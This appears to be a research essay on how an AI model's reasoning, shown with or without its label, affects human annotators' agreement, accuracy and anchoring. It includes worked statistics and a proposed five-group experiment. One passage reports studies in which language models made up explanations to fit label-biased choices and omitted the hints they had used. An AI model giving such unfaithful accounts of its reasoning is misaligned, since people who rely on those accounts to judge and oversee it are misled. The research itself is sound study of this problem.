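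The main aim was to train a program to choose the best kind of help for each question. It could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or the recommendation and explanation on request. The researchers trained it on decisions by 142 people, then tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants answered some questions alone, then a block with help available, then more questions alone. The final block measured what they had learned.

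Buçinca and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of wrong answers on questions where the AI was wrong and the participant received some form of help. With two options, a wrong answer to these questions always matches the AI's. The measure includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it is a looser standard than requiring people to do worse with help than without it. It still allows a fair comparison between randomly assigned groups that had help on every question.

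The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thinking and which had mattered in the meal experiments. They split participants into low and high groups at the median score of the original 142. The trait affected behaviour as well as attitudes. Among those 142, when help was available on request, the low group asked for it 21% of the time and the high group 52%.

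In the first experiment, overreliance was higher with an explanation alone than with the other kinds of help. This finding was exploratory, and the questions and people were not strictly comparable because the program had often chosen which help to show. Overreliance was almost uncorrelated with learning (r = .008), although people who learned more should have overrelied less if both depended on how hard they thought.

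The second experiment tested the finding properly by randomly assigning 160 people to see only an explanation on every question in the help block, and 146 to see a recommendation with its explanation. The AI was wrong on four of the 15 questions.

| Need for cognition | Learning with explanation alone | Overreliance with explanation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low (141 people) | Higher than with the recommendation too (p = .04) | Higher than with the recommendation too (p = .04) |
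| High (165 people) | Predicted increase not found | Predicted increase not found |

In the low group, hiding the recommendation made people more likely to choose the AI's wrong answer. This counts against the argument that working from reasons makes people more critical. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may think about a misleading explanation and find it plausible. Selective accessibility would predict the result, since participants who draw a conclusion from the AI's reason have mostly that reason in mind. They may also trust the conclusion more because it feels like their own, although the experiment did not test this.

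The evidence on learning is weaker than it looks. A comparison of two groups has one degree of freedom, but the reported p-value of .04 corresponds to two. With one, the same test statistic (F = 3.22) gives a p-value of about .075, above the usual threshold of .05. Learning also did not differ significantly across all six groups in the experiment. The overreliance result doesn't have the problem with degrees of freedom, but it is a single result from half of the participants.

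The exercise study also doesn't show that reasoning alone is worse than a bare suggested label, because its other group saw a recommendation with an explanation. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, reasoning without verdicts didn't clearly hurt performance when the model was wrong. Those participants could also see the evidence, whereas the explanations in the exercise study gave one fact with no source.

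The program trained for accuracy avoided much of the problem by often giving no help when the AI was wrong. In the second experiment, both groups made more accurate choices with it than with either fixed kind of help. The program used information about when the AI was wrong, which no real project has, but a project could withhold reasoning where the model has low confidence, because showing nothing there may well be safer than showing reasons without a label.

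### Whether the reasoning reflects how the model chose its label

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A leakage test can't establish this. "The speaker is complaining" reveals the label of the train sentence, but it doesn't help a reader predict how the model would label the sentence if "only" were removed. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation helps people or models predict a model's answers to altered questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets up such a test with human and model readers.

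*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from two small models raised a predictor's accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5% and from 66.2% to 71.5%. These gains are 11% and 16% of the possible improvement, so the explanations carried some information about the models but left most of their behaviour unexplained. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations to be more fluent did not necessarily make a model's answers easier to predict, so fluency is not a reliable sign that an explanation is informative.

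There is also direct evidence that models make up reasons to fit an answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models used hints to reach their answers but left the hints out of their step-by-step reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, language models compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers changed only the labels on the summaries, for instance by swapping those that identified which summary a language model had written. Both the choices and the explanations shifted towards the labels.

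Their remedy is to make the model write notes on each summary, with quotations, before it states any preference. The model can't edit these notes and has to base its scores on them. This made its choices and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. An annotation project could adapt the method by having the model list the cues for every label before it picks one, then showing annotators only that list. The list would also be less likely to reveal which label the model favours, because the model would not yet have chosen one to defend.

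Faithfulness matters less if annotators judge each reason on its merits, because a good point about "at least" remains good even if it played no part in the model's decision. It matters more if they treat the quality of the reasoning as a sign that the model is reliable. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they used logical fallacies in an explanation to judge how far to trust the system. Annotators can't judge a model this way if it can write a tidy defence of any label.

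### How persuasive wrong reasoning is

People may not find sound reasoning more convincing than unsound reasoning. In the planned tests of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models that argued for the truth had no advantage over models that argued for a falsehood. Participants relied more on an adviser that had been helpful before, so feedback gave them some protection. Annotators rarely get such feedback, and on subjective items there may be no correct answer to give them. Some participants realised that their adviser was unreliable, but they couldn't tell that it had been instructed to mislead them and wasn't just making mistakes.

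Persuasive errors do less damage when the model is meant to help and is usually right. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. For every model tested, more people corrected a wrong answer than abandoned a right one. The highest rate of harmful changes was 6.6%, for a small model. An annotation project could expect a similar net benefit on items that have a correct answer, although annotators who read the same analysis would tend to share its errors, as they do with suggested labels.

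Telling the model to sound impartial probably won't make its reasoning harmless either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction alone or with explanations written to be more or less persuasive. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not change. Everyone could see the prediction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect neutral reasoning has by itself.

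### When hiding the label should help

Hiding the label is most likely to prevent anchoring when the reasoning covers every plausible reading and annotators know enough to choose between them. Sentiment labelling can meet both conditions. But when there are only two labels, as in ReasonScaffold's opinion task, a reason against one is a reason for the other, so even a slight lean in the reasoning reveals the model's label.

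If the reasoning supports one label, hiding that label mostly adds a step. The annotator infers the label from the reasoning and may no longer think of it as the model's. The project team can't track the model's influence unless it stores the hidden label. Hiding the label can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, where people knew too little to judge the cues for themselves.

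Leakage is harmless when annotators would have chosen the same label unaided. Accurate reasoning about "The train was filthy and I missed my connection" will reveal a negative label, for example, but the sentence is plainly negative anyway. If a sentence is ambiguous, accurate reasoning should leave the reader undecided. Reasoning risks anchoring annotators when it is more one-sided than the item it describes. Projects can check for this by measuring leakage on items that annotators disagreed about when working unaided. If readers of the reasoning can confidently name the model's label for those items, the reasoning is favouring one label where the project wanted annotators to decide for themselves.

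## Whether annotators who agree more are labelling better

Reasoning that favours one label does no harm if that label is right. But when agreement rises after annotators read a model's reasoning, their labels may be more accurate or only more alike. Kappa can't show which, as Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge about their own results. If the items have correct answers, researchers can find out by checking annotators' accuracy on those the model gets wrong. For items without correct answers, a rise in agreement may mean that the dataset has lost information about how people read the text.

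### Why agreement rises

Suppose annotators disagree about the sentiment of "At least the train was only ten minutes late today", then all choose "negative" after reading the model's reasoning. Some of them may have missed the word "late" the first time and corrected their mistake, in which case their labels are better.

Labelling guidelines may not cover softened complaints. If the model's reasoning treats these as negative and annotators adopt that rule, their labels become more consistent, but they become more accurate only if the project team would have chosen the same rule.

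The model may also be wrong. For example, its reasoning may leave out that the passenger went on to praise the driver. Annotators who follow that reasoning then make the same mistake.

Annotators who see a model's reasoning may agree more because they correct mistakes, adopt the same new rule, or make the same errors as the model. Kappa rises by the same amount in each case if the same disagreements disappear, but a project can look for other signs of which one happened. Corrected mistakes should bring labels closer to those of experts who have seen no model output. A new rule affects one type of item, and annotators will probably keep applying it after the reasoning is removed. Shared errors match the model's label on items it gets wrong.

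Annotation projects have a reason not to examine too closely whether higher agreement means better labels. Most of the annotation managers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* tried to reach high agreement, partly so that outsiders would accept their data, although several knew that agreement doesn't imply correctness. One team coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes switched from single sentences to longer passages because this would raise agreement, but a remark that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once. The interviewee pointed out that repetition affects listeners, so the team had gained agreement by discarding relevant information.

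### Majority votes and shared errors

Sharing an error is worse than making the same number of errors separately, because a majority vote can correct only separate ones. Suppose five annotators label items with two possible labels, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

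If all five annotators instead copy a model that is right 80% of the time, they agree perfectly and their majority label is right 80% of the time. The table, which adds two cases, is based on the assumption that both labels are equally common.

| How the five annotators work | Accuracy of each | Kappa between pairs | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | .36 | 94% |
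| Independently, after correcting half their mistakes | 90% | .64 | 99% |
| Each copies the model on a random half of the items | 80% | .52 | 86% |
| All copy the model on every item | 80% | 1.00 | 80% |

Kappa rises in all of the last three rows, but the majority label becomes more accurate in only one of them. Copying doesn't make any individual annotator less accurate, so checking each person's work wouldn't reveal a problem. Out of 10,000 items, the majority label is wrong on about 580 when annotators work independently and 2,000 when they all copy the model. If the model were tested against these copied labels, it would score 100%. GPT-4's score rose for a similar reason when Schroeder and colleagues tested it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

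The 94% is optimistic because real annotators tend to find the same items hard. If each annotator is right on 95% of one half of the items and 65% of the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but the majority is right only about 88% of the time. Copying can also give better labels than either majority vote, because five people who copy a model that is 95% accurate will be right 95% of the time. The argument against shared errors is therefore strongest when the model is roughly as accurate as the annotators, and weakens as the model improves.

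### An early experiment on pre-annotation

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label the words of 50 English sentences by part of speech, such as noun or adjective, without help. The annotators later labelled the same sentences again by correcting a program's output. For 25 sentences, the output came from a program that was right about 96% of the time on a larger sample, and for the other 25, from one that was right about 82% of the time. Only one of the annotators had labelled parts of speech before.

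| Sentences | Help | Experienced annotator's accuracy | Other annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 | None | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| First 25 | Good program | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Other 25 | None | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Other 25 | Weak program | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Agreement, on a measure close to kappa, was .947 without help and .983 with the good program. Average accuracy also rose, so here the annotators who agreed more were labelling better. With the weak program, agreement was almost the same as without help (.944), even though the experienced annotator became clearly less accurate.

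Fort and Sagot also report that the experienced annotator made more random errors without help and more systematic ones with the good program, typically labelling a past participle as an adjective, as the program tended to do. Their error counts show the two annotators converging on this mistake. Without help, the experienced annotator made it at most once in 50 sentences and the other made it nine times. With the good program, each made it four times in 25 sentences. Those four were nearly half of the experienced annotator's remaining errors.

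Two annotators and 50 sentences are not much evidence. Both had also seen the sentences before, so practice may explain some of the change. The reference labels also contained mistakes. But a second annotator is supposed to catch the first one's errors, and that works less well when both tend to make the same ones.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Correct answers are easier to define for parts of speech than for sentiment or offensiveness. Researchers call differences between annotators human label variation when they have valid reasons, rather than coming from a misread instruction or a wrong click. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that projects should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it records the range of people's values. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated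 chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

They recommend that projects publish every annotator's labels and recruit annotators who reflect the population whose views matter, as survey researchers do. When a project needs a single decision, they suggest taking a majority vote and recording the dissenting opinions beside the result, as courts do.

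Preserving individual labels is most useful if people differ in consistent ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators in one dataset differed in how often they used each label and how often they agreed with one another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds such differences into a statistical model. The traditional model gives each item j one true value, μ_j, and treats every departure from it as error. The paper replaces μ_j with μ_ij, the label that annotator i believes is correct for item j, and adds random noise around it.

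Showing annotators a model's reasoning could raise agreement in two ways. It could reduce the noise in their labels, which brings each label closer to what that annotator really thinks, or it could move everyone's μ_ij towards the model's reading, which replaces what they think.

For subjective items, researchers can measure the second effect by comparing the spread of labels with and without help. *What Majority Labels Hide* mentions one suitable measure, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each label's share. Suppose 40% of unaided annotators call the train sentence positive, 35% negative and 25% neutral, and the shares become 20%, 65% and 15% after they read the model's reasoning. The distance is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60. Two groups of unaided annotators would also differ a little by chance, so researchers should compare the 0.60 with the distance between two such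 groups.

### The case against keeping all of it

Annotators can disagree without holding different considered views. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists momentary inattention and fatigue among the causes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which studies data for systems that do tasks such as recognising objects, reports that vague guidelines increase disagreement and make the resulting models less accurate. Differences in how annotators use a rating scale can also produce disagreement. One of the annotators who scored Estonian texts for Gailit and colleagues gave 625 of the 1,000 texts either 0 or 100, the two ends of the scale. Anyone who used the middle of the scale would have appeared to disagree with that annotator about many texts.

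Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, tried to estimate how much disagreement comes from each cause. Crowdworkers had labelled how one sentence relates to the next, for instance as its cause or as a contrast, by choosing a linking word. The researchers examined 300 labels, three for each of 100 pairs of sentences. In 35% of cases, the label matched at least one of the other two. They attributed the rest as follows:

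| Cause | Share of all labels | Share of disagreeing labels (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Real ambiguity | 31% | 48% |
| Missed cues or complex sentences | 15% | 23% |
| Annotation error | 11% | 17% |
| Design of the task | 8% | 12% |

These figures give some support to both sides. Ambiguity was the largest cause, but slightly more than half of the disagreeing labels had another explanation. Reasoning that points out overlooked words could legitimately help with the missed cues and complex sentences. However, the boundaries between causes are uncertain because the researchers had to infer why workers chose their labels. Some workers also seemed to choose "no direct relation" whenever a pair was difficult, which looks like a preference in the data but is a way of coping with uncertainty.

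Asking the same people to label the same items again gives another estimate. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later without help.

| Task | Match with another person | Match with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
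| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

When labelling sentiment, annotators disagreed with one another about 36% of the time and with their own earlier labels about 31% of the time. Stable differences between people therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement. The gap was larger when annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task that many researchers consider more objective. The items were unusually contentious because the researchers had picked ones on which earlier annotators disagreed.

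Annotators who change their labels aren't necessarily careless, since someone who sees two good readings may pick a different one each time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, but they couldn't confirm this. Two experts who sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward agreed poorly with each other (kappas of .02 to .47), and their categories didn't predict how consistent the crowdworkers had been.

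*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct method with two rounds. Annotators first explain their labels, then judge whether each explanation makes its label valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made an error, while one who still accepts it has probably expressed a real difference in interpretation. This method would suit projects that need to remove errors without forcing annotators to agree, though writing explanations takes much longer than choosing labels.

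The remedy depends on the cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends retraining or feedback when annotators don't follow the instructions, and better instructions when the existing ones leave the answer open. It suggests removing or reprocessing items that lack the necessary information. It also treats a label as faulty if it comes from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI answering a question about human preferences. A person who copies the model's preference creates much the same problem.

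### A test that would settle the dispute

Supporters of reasoning without the label expect it to correct mistakes, while sceptics expect it to spread the model's reading. One experiment could test both predictions. Annotators would first label every item alone, and the researchers would then randomly assign them to one of five groups for a second look:

1. no help
2. evidence, such as quotations, relevant guideline rules or highlighted words
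3. reasoning without the label
4. the label alone
5. the label with the same reasoning

Both groups that see the reasoning should see the same text, so that they differ only in whether they also see the label. The researchers should also measure beforehand how often people can guess the hidden label from the reasoning, since a null result would mean little if everyone could.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
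|---|---|
| Reasoning without the label against no help | The whole effect of the proposal, beyond that of looking again |
| Reasoning without the label against label with reasoning | The effect of hiding the label |
| Reasoning without the label against evidence | The effect of adding an argument |
| Label alone against no help | The effect of seeing an answer |

The group without help is the control that the ReasonScaffold experiment lacked.

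Experts who have not seen the model's output should set the correct answer for some items, and the model should be wrong on perhaps a quarter of these. A much higher share of errors could teach annotators to distrust the model more than they would in a real project. A good model may be wrong on only 5% of ordinary items, so the experts would have to label about 2,000 to find 100 errors. Natural errors are worth this effort because they include the reasoning the model actually writes when it is wrong.

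The researchers would measure the accuracy of individual annotators and of each group's majority vote, separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong.

Anchoring needs a measure of its own. The relevant labels are those that differed from the model's in the first pass:

net movement = share that change to the model's label with help − share that change to it in the group without help

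Suppose that annotators change 30% of these labels to the model's in the reasoning group and 8% in the group without help. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net movement of 22 percentage points, which excludes changes that people would have made just by looking again.

The most informative result is how net movement differs between kinds of item. If it is 40 points where the model is right and 5 where it is wrong, annotators are using the reasoning to tell good answers from bad ones, as supporters predict. If it is 22 points on both, they are following the model whether or not it is right. Subjective items have no right answer to recognise, so substantial net movement on them suggests that the model is changing the readings the project wanted to collect, unless annotators say they had overlooked something.

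Annotators who follow the model whether or not it is right could still become more accurate overall. For example, if showing the reasoning raises their accuracy from 85% to 92% on items the model gets right and lowers it from 70% to 60% on items it gets wrong, individual accuracy improves whenever the model is right on more than about 59% of items. For a task with correct answers, a project with a strong model might accept the extra errors on items the model gets wrong, if the majority vote also becomes more accurate.

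### How large the test has to be

The items that the model gets wrong determine the size of the experiment. Suppose that people who look again without help make errors on 30% of them, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with reasoning. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Jacob Beck and colleagues used the same two standards to plan their experiment with planted errors. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 judgements per group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400 per group.

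These figures assume independent judgements. Several judgements from one person are not independent, because someone who trusts the model on one item will probably trust it on others. Researchers correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each person judges 20 items that the model gets wrong and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each group then needs about 690 judgements from 35 people, or 175 people across the five groups. With a quarter of the items wrong, each person would label 80 items twice.

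The experiment should also use many different items that the model labelled wrongly, with enough annotators labelling each one for a majority vote. If everyone judged the same 20, the result might depend on peculiarities of those 20 sentences. The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, and the most useful would be reasoning without the label against no help. Comparing all four kinds of help with no help, and correcting for the number of tests, would take about 500 independent judgements per group instead of 350. Measuring net movement also takes more data, because it uses only the labels that initially differed from the model's.

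### Checks for a working project

Most projects can't run a five-group experiment, but they can have people label a random subset of items without help. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this to check how a model had sorted 60 passages of AI agents' work into types such as planning and verification. Two people labelled all 60 passages and a third labelled 56, without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched an individual person's 76.0% of the time, while people's labels matched one another's 63.2% of the time. The model's labels also matched the majority label on 50 of the 55 passages that had one. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%.

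A project can check for anchoring by comparing how often aided and unaided annotators choose the model's label on similar random samples. About 290 independent labels from each group are enough to detect a difference between 70% and 80%. The comparison works best if the unaided annotators have never seen the model's reasoning. Turning off the help for a few random items is cheaper, but it can underestimate the model's influence if annotators have already learned its rules.

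If annotators agree with the model more often, that doesn't show whether its influence is harmful. To test this, the project can plant wrong reasoning on a small share of items whose labels experts have already settled. For "The train was filthy and I missed my connection", the planted reasoning might be that the speaker is only listing events, so the label should be "neutral". Other annotators should label the same items without help, so that the project can subtract ordinary mistakes. Some of the planted reasoning should come from the model's real errors on harder items, because people may reject an absurd argument about an easy sentence but follow a subtle one about a harder sentence. In a study by Jacob Beck and colleagues, for example, participants caught most garbled figures but missed most errors that broke a rule in the instructions.

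Fifty planted readings would give only a rough estimate. If annotators followed 30% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. An estimate this rough can still distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one. The project should tell annotators at the start that some of the reasoning will be wrong, and keep the planted items out of the final dataset.

Projects can also add repeated items, which show how consistent each person is, and items with an obvious answer, which catch inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both when people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different people's ratings of similarity in meaning had a Krippendorff's alpha of only .329. People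 who are consistent over time but disagree with each other probably have different standards, and pushing them to agree could remove those differences. Repeated items can't detect anchoring by themselves, because an annotator who follows the same model reasoning both times will also look consistent.
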